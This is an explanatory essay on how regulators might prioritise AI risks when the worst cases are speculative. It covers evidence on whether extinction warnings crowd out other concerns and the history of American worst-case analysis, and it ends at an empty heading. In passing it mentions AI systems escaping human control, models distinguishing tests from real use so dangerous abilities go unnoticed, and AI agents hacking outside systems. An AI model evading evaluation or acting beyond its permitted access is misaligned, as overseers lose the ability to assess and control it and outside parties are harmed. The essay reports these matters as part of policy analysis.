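# Deciding which AI risks to regulate when the worst cases are speculative

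## What the dispute is about

Governments use laws, standards and official powers to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Much of the argument over AI regulation is about priorities. Regulators have limited staff, time and political support, and every rule they write uses some of each. They could address many harms, which vary enormously in how bad they would be and how much anyone knows about them.

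*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers much of that list. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which is part of a series that governments started after a 2023 summit on AI safety. Fraud is near one end of the list. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and researchers have documented many cases, though nobody has good figures for how common they are. Attackers also use AI to find flaws in software. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The evidence is weaker still for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time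 could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities. Human extinction is at the far end of the list.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or enormous losses, though each law or study sets its own threshold. The narrower term "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026), for example, dismisses extinction but takes seriously what it labels "crisis risks", such as a wave of AI-assisted hacking that costs lives without ending civilization. Many of the gravest risks also involve speculative scenarios, which are chains of events leading to harm with at least one essential step that nobody has observed and no accepted model covers. Calling a scenario speculative in this sense does not imply that it is false or unlikely.

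Few regulators are equipped to sort such a list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It described the institutions that could supply independent assessments as "embryonic".

### Three complaints about worst cases

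Critics of regulating for the worst case make three complaints, often together, and each takes different evidence to answer. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) make all three in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a study of how security planners use fictional scenarios. They argue that the probabilities of different outcomes in AI-based conflict are nearly impossible to calculate. They also complain that a well-known story, in which an AI built to make paperclips exterminates humanity, draws attention away from more likely dangers. Finally, they warn of the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain.

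One complaint is that nobody can give a usable probability for extinction by AI. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), develop it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar events happened before, as a car insurer does, but they find no such set of past events, or reference class, for extinction by AI. A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a trusted model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a model of technical progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can score a forecaster's record on an event that has never happened. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, as saying that extinction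 forecasts are "better understood as prophecies". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is empirical, so they allow that better evidence could in theory make such estimates usable one day, though they do not expect it to.

The crowding-out claim is that attention, money or political effort spent on one risk reduces what is spent on another. Its defenders include people who worry a good deal about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) blames a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies for making the situation worse. The Los Angeles Times column says extinction warnings push aside problems such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Checking whether this happens requires records of spending, coverage and legislation, and the answer does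 not depend on how likely extinction is.

The remaining complaint is that worst-case reasoning can justify any restriction. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an official multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh the cost of almost any rule. At a probability of one in a million, the figure is still 8,000. If the official also counts everyone who might otherwise have been born, the loss becomes so large that even a minute probability of it outweighs every other consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything one gives up on earth by believing.

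The same reasoning can support opposite policies, because restrictions have worst cases of their own. Montgomery and Nelson recount an argument that American nuclear planners, in preparing for a surprise attack, kept weapons on hair-trigger alert and so raised the chance of an accidental launch. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That prediction is in tension with their view that nobody can estimate the risk, but it does show that aiming to avoid the worst case doesn't settle whether to restrict AI.

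Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the others. An official might agree that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, and still find that warnings about it brought new money for work on fraud. Another might have a precise, well-founded probability and still be alarmed by the conclusions that follow from multiplying it by the size of the harm.

### The evidence dilemma

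The opposing worry is that governments often have to decide before the evidence is in, because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed to serious damage.

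In its strongest form, the worry is that waiting would not solve the problem of slow evidence, because several of its causes do not go away with time. Major legislation takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, and by the time one generation of models has been studied properly, people are using the next. Developers keep private much of what they know about what went into their models and what their internal tests found. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Tests before release are a poor guide to what a model will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

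A further difficulty with the gravest harms is that clear evidence may come too late to act on, as the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 warns. With extinction this is true almost by definition, because the observation that would settle the argument is the extinction itself. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply to them, the law professor Tokson describes a hypothetical agency whose own scientists report that a new technology could cause enormous harm to the population. Most researchers in the field agree, but nobody can quantify the danger. Tokson asks whether the agency should do nothing until somebody can. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he concedes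 that the uncertainty about AI is greater. This is a good argument against treating the lack of a precise probability as a reason for inaction. It gives less guidance on which action to take, and Tokson accepts that a rule could still be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocks outweigh the uncertain harms it prevents.

Under the evidence dilemma, waiting is a choice with drawbacks, and an official has to defend it like any other choice. The dilemma is not in itself an argument for regulation.

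### Risk, uncertainty and irreversibility

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "risk", which covers situations that call for different tools. The economist Frank Knight distinguished between these situations in 1921. In the strict sense, a person faces risk when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a car insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year, but it has records of thousands of similar drivers and can set a premium that covers the losses.

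Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give defensible probabilities for them. Suppose a couple is considering a house beside an empty lot. They can say that the lot might become flats, a school or a nightclub, or stay empty. They have no record from which to work out the odds for that lot, so an estimate such as "15% nightclub" would be a hunch, but they must still decide whether to buy.

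*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, lies beyond Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone estimate their probabilities. Any list could omit the event that happens. This claim seems right for extinction and loss of control, but much less so for fraud, where banks and police could in principle collect the figures an insurer would want. Regulators therefore face several kinds of ignorance at once, and a method that suits one risk may be useless for another.

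Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm or a decision cannot be undone without unacceptable losses. It is separate from uncertainty. A homeowner can put off felling a hundred-year-old oak until next year, but cannot replace it within a lifetime once it is felled, and all of this is known in advance. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Rules can also be hard to undo, which is why Bengio and colleagues speak of "entrenching" ineffective ones. But a legislature can repeal a bad law, with some difficulty and delay, whereas extinction is permanent.

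### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental law has dealt with this combination of serious harm and poor evidence for decades, mostly through the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify delaying protection against serious harm. These rules differ so much that asking whether someone is for or against precaution is nearly meaningless.

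The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. States can still object on other grounds, so a government could apply the principle faithfully and decide to do nothing because of the cost.

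The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the innovator. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, for example, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners held that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. On a strict reading, nobody may proceed with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, so this reading would stop a great deal of AI development. Supporters of a halt may welcome that result, but anyone who wants a lighter rule needs a different principle.

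Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who call for restrictions on freedom must justify their estimates, and that the state should not limit liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that taking this standard seriously would strike down a huge part of existing law. Tokson supports precaution when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Policymakers may then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Deciding whether a risk is nontrivial requires some judgement about its likelihood, even though maximin was meant to work without exact probabilities.

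### False alarms and missed warnings

Wherever the burden of proof falls, regulators will make two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, where they regulate a hazard that turns out to be harmless, and missed warnings, where they fail to regulate one that turns out to be real.

Montgomery and Nelson give an example of each error from American security policy. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI and the aviation authorities did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought the plot highly unlikely. In reaction, officials lowered their standard of evidence under the one percent doctrine and made the other error, hypervigilance about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which Montgomery and Nelson call a tragic example of such thinking taken to its limit.

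When real hazards and harmless ones look alike, a regulator that can change only how much evidence it requires has to trade false alarms against missed hazards. In an invented example, a regulator faces 100 suspected hazards, of which 10 are real, and has only patchy evidence about each. If it acts on faint evidence, it might regulate 50 and catch 9 of the real ones, with 41 false alarms and 1 missed hazard. If it demands strong evidence, it might regulate only 8 and catch 4, with 4 false alarms and 6 missed hazards. To reduce both errors together, it needs better evidence.

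Regulation prompted by a false alarm may cause deaths as well as lost profit. *Radical Optionality* uses the example of nuclear energy to explain why many people distrust early regulation of AI. Excessive rules arguably kept nuclear power, a clean source of energy, from becoming cheap, and air pollution from the fuels that people burned instead has likely killed hundreds of thousands of people. If that is even roughly correct, false alarms and missed warnings can both kill on a large scale. Still, a society can usually recover from a false alarm, which is not true of every missed warning.

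### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For years the dispute was mainly about the future. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) notes that warnings of extinction are nothing new. By February 2026, however, Yoshua Bengio could say in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The subject later drew wide public attention when AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, hacked outside systems. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning of human extinction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and pacing development in the United States and China. GZERO Media reports that President Trump immediately rejected the idea for fear of losing the American lead. OpenAI withheld a new model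 over safety concerns, and AI executives then agreed at the White House to voluntary internal controls and outside audits. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that ran in The Korea Times, attributes the agent incidents largely to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate, but it also calls for Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and fund the testing of high-risk models. With even those who advise calm asking for legislation, lawmakers have to decide which risks it should cover and how much evidence to require first.

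Once it is clear whether warnings of catastrophe draw effort away from other risks, a regulator can decide which AI risks to regulate one step at a time. It can ask first whether a scenario has enough support to consider, then how far to trust its probability estimate, which decision rule applies, how the risk ranks against others, and finally what measure the evidence justifies.

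## Whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from other risks

Warnings of catastrophe are more likely to crowd out other risks where space, time or money is fixed. A person can start to worry about extinction without worrying any less about fraud, but a front page, a parliamentary timetable and a foundation's annual budget all have limits. Researchers therefore need to test the claim separately for public concern, media coverage, legislators' time, research money, and precautions against better-grounded catastrophes such as pandemics and large cyberattacks. The evidence on public concern is far better than the evidence on the rest.

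### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from other risks in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

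Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

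Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. If extinction warnings displace other worries, participants who read them should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does.

The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

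| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
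| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and in that many tests some differences will look large by chance.

Only one difference in the table passes that threshold, an increase in concern. But the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment only just misses it. The third experiment did not replicate that fall, though it had no British participants and so cannot rule out a fall in Britain.

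The experiments have two larger limits. Participants read five headlines once, rather than following months of coverage. They could also give every risk the top score in the ratings shown in the table, whereas a minister with a budget has to choose. Some participants also ranked outcomes against each other, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, which is about as much as the data support. A review of how people talk about AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but adds that it does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise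 and regulatory attention.

Polls from autumn 2026 also suggest that the public has not lost sight of everyday harms, even after far more extinction warnings than five headlines. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October survey in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and only 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. In the poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. None of these polls tracked the same people before and after the warnings.

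### Media coverage and the Coxon resignation

The case for crowding out looks stronger in the media. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old hardly known outside the industry, announced his or her resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a post on X that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post with a similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. By the following week Coxon's total was over 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News had all run interviews.

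Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that many Americans had turned against AI data centres earlier in the year, so the audience was already hostile to the industry. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

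Narayanan and Kapoor think the episode shows something wrong with the media. In an October 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare it with the summer's revelations that AI agents had hacked outside systems. The hacks had actually happened, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say they drew "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon's predictions later did. This is an impression, since the essay gives no count of articles, and one post's view count is a poor measure of press coverage. Still, the gap seems wide enough that counting articles would probably also show more coverage of the predictions.

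Unequal coverage does not show that warnings of catastrophe displace news of other risks. The hacks got little coverage even before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot be the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute the lack of coverage to hacks being in the news every day and to these having done no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have sent some readers back to the subject of hacking, since PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) directed readers to an explainer on agents that hack systems. Showing displacement would require counting stories about hacking, fraud or bias before and after September and finding fewer afterwards.

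The AI researcher Nathan Lambert worries that extinction warnings will discredit other AI risks, which could happen even while attention to those risks grows. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks deserve debate. After Coxon, Lambert says, there is only a narrow path for people who believe in AI risks but do not fear extinction, and opponents of regulation will dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". This is a forecast, and polls so far give no sign that the public has begun to dismiss the other risks.

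### Concern without priority

Politicians can safely ignore a problem that worries most voters if it decides almost nobody's vote. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern about AI, which is high when pollsters ask about it, from salience, which is how highly people rank AI against other issues. They cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

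Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong message for getting public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

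Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, and they take extinction risk seriously in their paper, so they would not have hoped for this result. But the test made the themes compete, so it can rank them but cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. It also did not measure what people did afterwards.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence of behaviour. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption and the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), but the share for data centres is still far above half a percent. Both figures can be right, because a voter may care about data centres without calling AI the country's most important problem.

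Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In the article's August survey on why Americans opposed the centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI and the industry. The Los Angeles Times column that said extinction warnings push other problems aside had named environmental damage from data centres as one of those problems. Two months after the most widely read extinction warning so far, data centres were influencing votes across the country.

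### Legislators' time

Crowding out is more likely in legislatures, since a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend the same day on deepfakes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), partly to check whether this happens. In their version, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

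The record on legislation did not fit well with the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from other risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs, since work such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

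One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. A handful of examples is also weaker evidence than a count of bills and hearings would be. But the examples do refute the strong version of the claim, that lawmakers forget about present harms once extinction is on the agenda.

Critics can point to influence over the people who set the policy agenda. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes one case. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, ran a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access to policymakers, but it would be evidence that other risks were crowded out only if the senators then neglected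 an issue they would otherwise have taken up.

Since September 2026 the warnings have taken up much more political conversation than legislative time. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But the House of Representatives began a seven-week recess soon after the resignation, and according to Understanding AI, any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year.

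Supporters of the warnings argue, as Swoboda and colleagues do, that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating present systems because it draws attention to a broader range of risks. A frightened legislature might pass a general AI law whose duties to report incidents or allow outside testing also protect people from fraud. It might equally pass a narrow law about extreme risks and decide that no more regulation is needed. The Congress elected in November will be a much better test of which happens than anything so far, because the Democrats who won it have electoral reasons to regulate AI and many of their voters care mostly about data centres.

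### Research money and the arithmetic of priorities

Müller and Spielkamp say that speculative long-term risks receive outsized resources. Their main figure, from a 2023 source, is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But funding for alignment can grow without funding for other work shrinking, and Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found continued funding for organisations working on AI ethics. To tell whether warnings of extinction diverted money from other risks, we would need to know what donors would have funded without those warnings, and neither finding shows this.

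AlgorithmWatch also objects on principle to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other. They think this stops working once a funder counts future generations in expected deaths, because extinction then outweighs every present injustice and the calculation leaves out human rights.

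They are right about any funder who follows that arithmetic strictly, because such a funder intends to take money from work on present harms. But a person can fear extinction for the sake of people alive now, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that many who warn of it also care about present risks. The objection therefore counts against one method of dividing up money, and a government can listen to the warnings without adopting that method.

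### Pandemics, cyberattacks and other plausible catastrophes

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that warnings of extinction from AI mainly take attention from other catastrophes. Its writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, say the AI safety debate has fixated on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected plausible disasters and deliberate misuse. One of their examples is a 2025 RAND study of extinction scenarios, which ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

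The example shows a danger for regulators, since an official who acts only on risks of extinction will set aside almost every disaster that has a known mechanism. RAND, however, was studying extinction, so it had to ask whether each scenario led to it. The essay offers no evidence that anyone did less to prevent nuclear war as a result.

The history of pandemic and cybersecurity risks, much of it recounted by Narayanan and Kapoor, is also evidence against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe take attention from them. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most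 of them. Cybersecurity is even less prepared, because its experts rarely even model catastrophic failure.

Most of this neglect began well before extinction by AI became major news. AI as Normal Technology attributes the lack of preparation for pandemics to voters, who reward spending on relief but not on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, with championing pandemic preparedness. That movement is also behind much of the concern about extinction by AI, so at least in this case, the same people warned about both risks.

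### Harms that build up slowly

Dramatic scenarios may especially distract from harms that build up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the term "accumulative risk" from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who uses it for the gradual erosion of a society's resilience. One of their examples is journalism. People who get an answer from a chatbot click through to news sites far less often than people who use a search engine, which speeds up the decline of traditional news organisations. Local papers could then close, leaving nobody to report on the council or the water company, and people might have no source of information they trust when an emergency arrives years later.

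No single step in that story is a catastrophe, and no one could point to the day a catastrophe began. People get used to slow decay because it is so common, whereas pandemics are rare enough to forget. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate against a grave threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and complain that longtermists give it far less attention, though they concede that the bias they suspect needs empirical research.

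The usual division of AI risks into catastrophes and everyday harms makes the problem worse. A regulator with a separate team for each will probably send every early step to the everyday-harms team, where it looks minor, and nobody will assess the steps together. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used a similar division between existential and immediate risks, so they provide little evidence on this problem. The public does notice some of these harms when asked. In the poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

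### The charge of a corporate tactic

Some critics think the warnings are meant to distract. Müller and Spielkamp note that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander adds that company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, for example, was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a strong answer to the charge of insincerity, but even sincere warnings could take up time that a committee would otherwise spend on other risks.

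### A verdict for each channel

Warnings of catastrophe probably do not reduce public concern about other AI risks. In experiments and polls, people who hear that AI could cause human extinction still worry about jobs and hacking, although nobody has tested the effect of hearing such warnings for years.

The risk of extinction can attract far more media attention than better-documented dangers. There is no proof that it takes attention away from those dangers, and the order of events suggests that it did not in the case of the agent hacks.

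Legislators have limited time, so warnings of catastrophe could realistically draw their attention away from other AI risks. American lawmakers had not stopped working on present harms by 2024, though the next Congress still could.

There is too little evidence on research funding to say whether warnings of catastrophe generally draw money away from other risks. This is likely when a funder ranks causes strictly by longtermist calculations. A public research agency could avoid it by setting aside a separate budget for present harms.

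Governments were underprepared for pandemics and cyberattacks long before AI extinction became a political subject, so warnings of extinction are not the main reason these risks are neglected. If regulators dropped the speculative scenarios, the time and money saved would not necessarily go to pandemics and cyberattacks.

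## Deciding whether a scenario has enough support to consider

A regulator cannot study every disaster someone can describe, so it needs a way to decide which scenarios deserve staff time. It has to require less than proof, which would exclude everything new, but more than the fact that someone can imagine the scenario, which would exclude nothing. Courts and government agencies have argued over where to set this threshold since the 1970s, mostly in disputes about deer, weedkiller and meat, and the tests they arrived at also work for AI.

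### The trouble with "if and then"

In *If and Then*, a critique of speculative ethics about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a common mistake in arguments about future technology. A writer starts with a supposition, then draws a consequence that demands attention now. For example, a writer might argue, "If an AI system could copy itself onto any computer in the world, then nobody could switch it off, so governments must act today." This leads the reader to debate what governments must do, even though nobody has shown that a system could copy itself in that way.

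Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. This is a version of the crowding-out claim, for which the evidence is mixed. But his objection to arguments that move from "if" to "then" would hold even if attention were unlimited, because those arguments give no reason to believe the "if".

Montgomery and Nelson raise a similar objection to basing security policy on fictional scenarios. A good story needs detail, and each detail is one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true. Adding detail can therefore make a scenario more convincing but less likely.

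These objections apply to a way of arguing and don't show that any particular scenario is false. People often plan around suppositions. An office holds a fire drill without predicting a fire, and people don't call this speculative, because they know how fires start. Montgomery and Nelson's own example of a missed warning is the plot to use aircraft as weapons, which officials had dismissed as highly unlikely. A regulator should therefore ask what supports the supposition, without insisting that the event has already happened.

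### American law and the worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires American federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often do not know what the effects will be. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, wrote a rule for such cases.

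Under that rule, an agency first had to disclose what it did not know. If the missing information was essential to the choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If it could not, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) gives an example from the Council's guidance. An agency planning a cooling-water plant does not know how many young fish the plant will suck in, so it must consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

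That seems reasonable, but the courts took the rule much further. Two agencies were spraying herbicides on forests in Oregon without conclusive data on a safe dose. In 1984 a federal appeals court ordered both to assume in their analyses that the herbicides caused cancer, whether or not credible data supported this, and only then consider how likely the assumption was. The Council complained that one of the agencies had found no credible data linking the herbicides to cancer at any dose. The court had in effect made Nordmann's "if and then" a legal duty.

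The Council's first remedy, proposed in 1983, was to let agencies leave out extremely unlikely effects. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of improbable disasters, and the Council withdrew the proposal the next year. It then asked for comments twice more, received 345 in all, and in 1986 abolished the requirement to analyze worst cases.

In the Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, the Council argued that the duty to do a worst case analysis could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". It had given a more precise reason in 1985, when it said that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. For example, a supertanker might spill its whole cargo, or spill it during a storm, or spill it during a storm while the clean-up crews are on strike. The method has no rule for when to stop. The risk researcher Paul Slovic told the Council that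 nobody knew how to do a worst case analysis.

Under the replacement rule, an agency that could not obtain important information had to do four things:

1. state that the information was missing;
2. explain why it mattered;
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence;
4. evaluate the possible effects with theories or research methods that scientists generally accept.

Unlikely catastrophes still counted if the analysis had credible scientific evidence, did not rest on pure conjecture, and stayed within the "rule of reason", the courts' name for a common-sense limit on what an agency must examine. A court explained in 1973 that an agency need not "foresee the unforeseeable", but could not refuse to write a statement merely because doing so involved some forecasting.

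The Council deliberately left the term "credible scientific evidence" broad. It expected that accepted methods would often include ordinary professional practices such as literature searches and peer review. Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views if accepted methods supported them, so a scenario did not need the support of most scientists.

### Methow Valley and the Exxon Valdez

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on a mountain in Washington State but could not say how much the development would harm a large herd of mule deer. An appeals court had demanded a worst case analysis, even though the Council had abolished that duty, because it thought older court decisions required one. The justices disagreed, holding that the Act requires agencies to deal with uncertainty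 but not by that method, and that the Council had good reasons for dropping it.

The Court also held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort after studying the deer properly, even if the entire herd would be lost. If a scenario passes the American test, an agency therefore has to analyze it but does not have to act on it.

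A law journal note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), defends the old rule. While the justices were preparing their opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. According to Exxon, tankers had safely passed through the same waters about nine thousand times. The note treats the spill as proof that agencies need worst case analysis, and argues that the Council dropped the duty because it made development-minded agencies' projects look bad.

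The argument about motives is plausible, since agencies had lost several lawsuits under the rule. The spill is weaker evidence, because a large spill in Alaska would easily have met the 1986 conditions. Tankers had run aground and lost their cargo before 1989, and everyone understood how such accidents happened. The spill does show that a long run of safe passages is a poor reason to ignore a hazard with a known mechanism.

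### What remains of the American test

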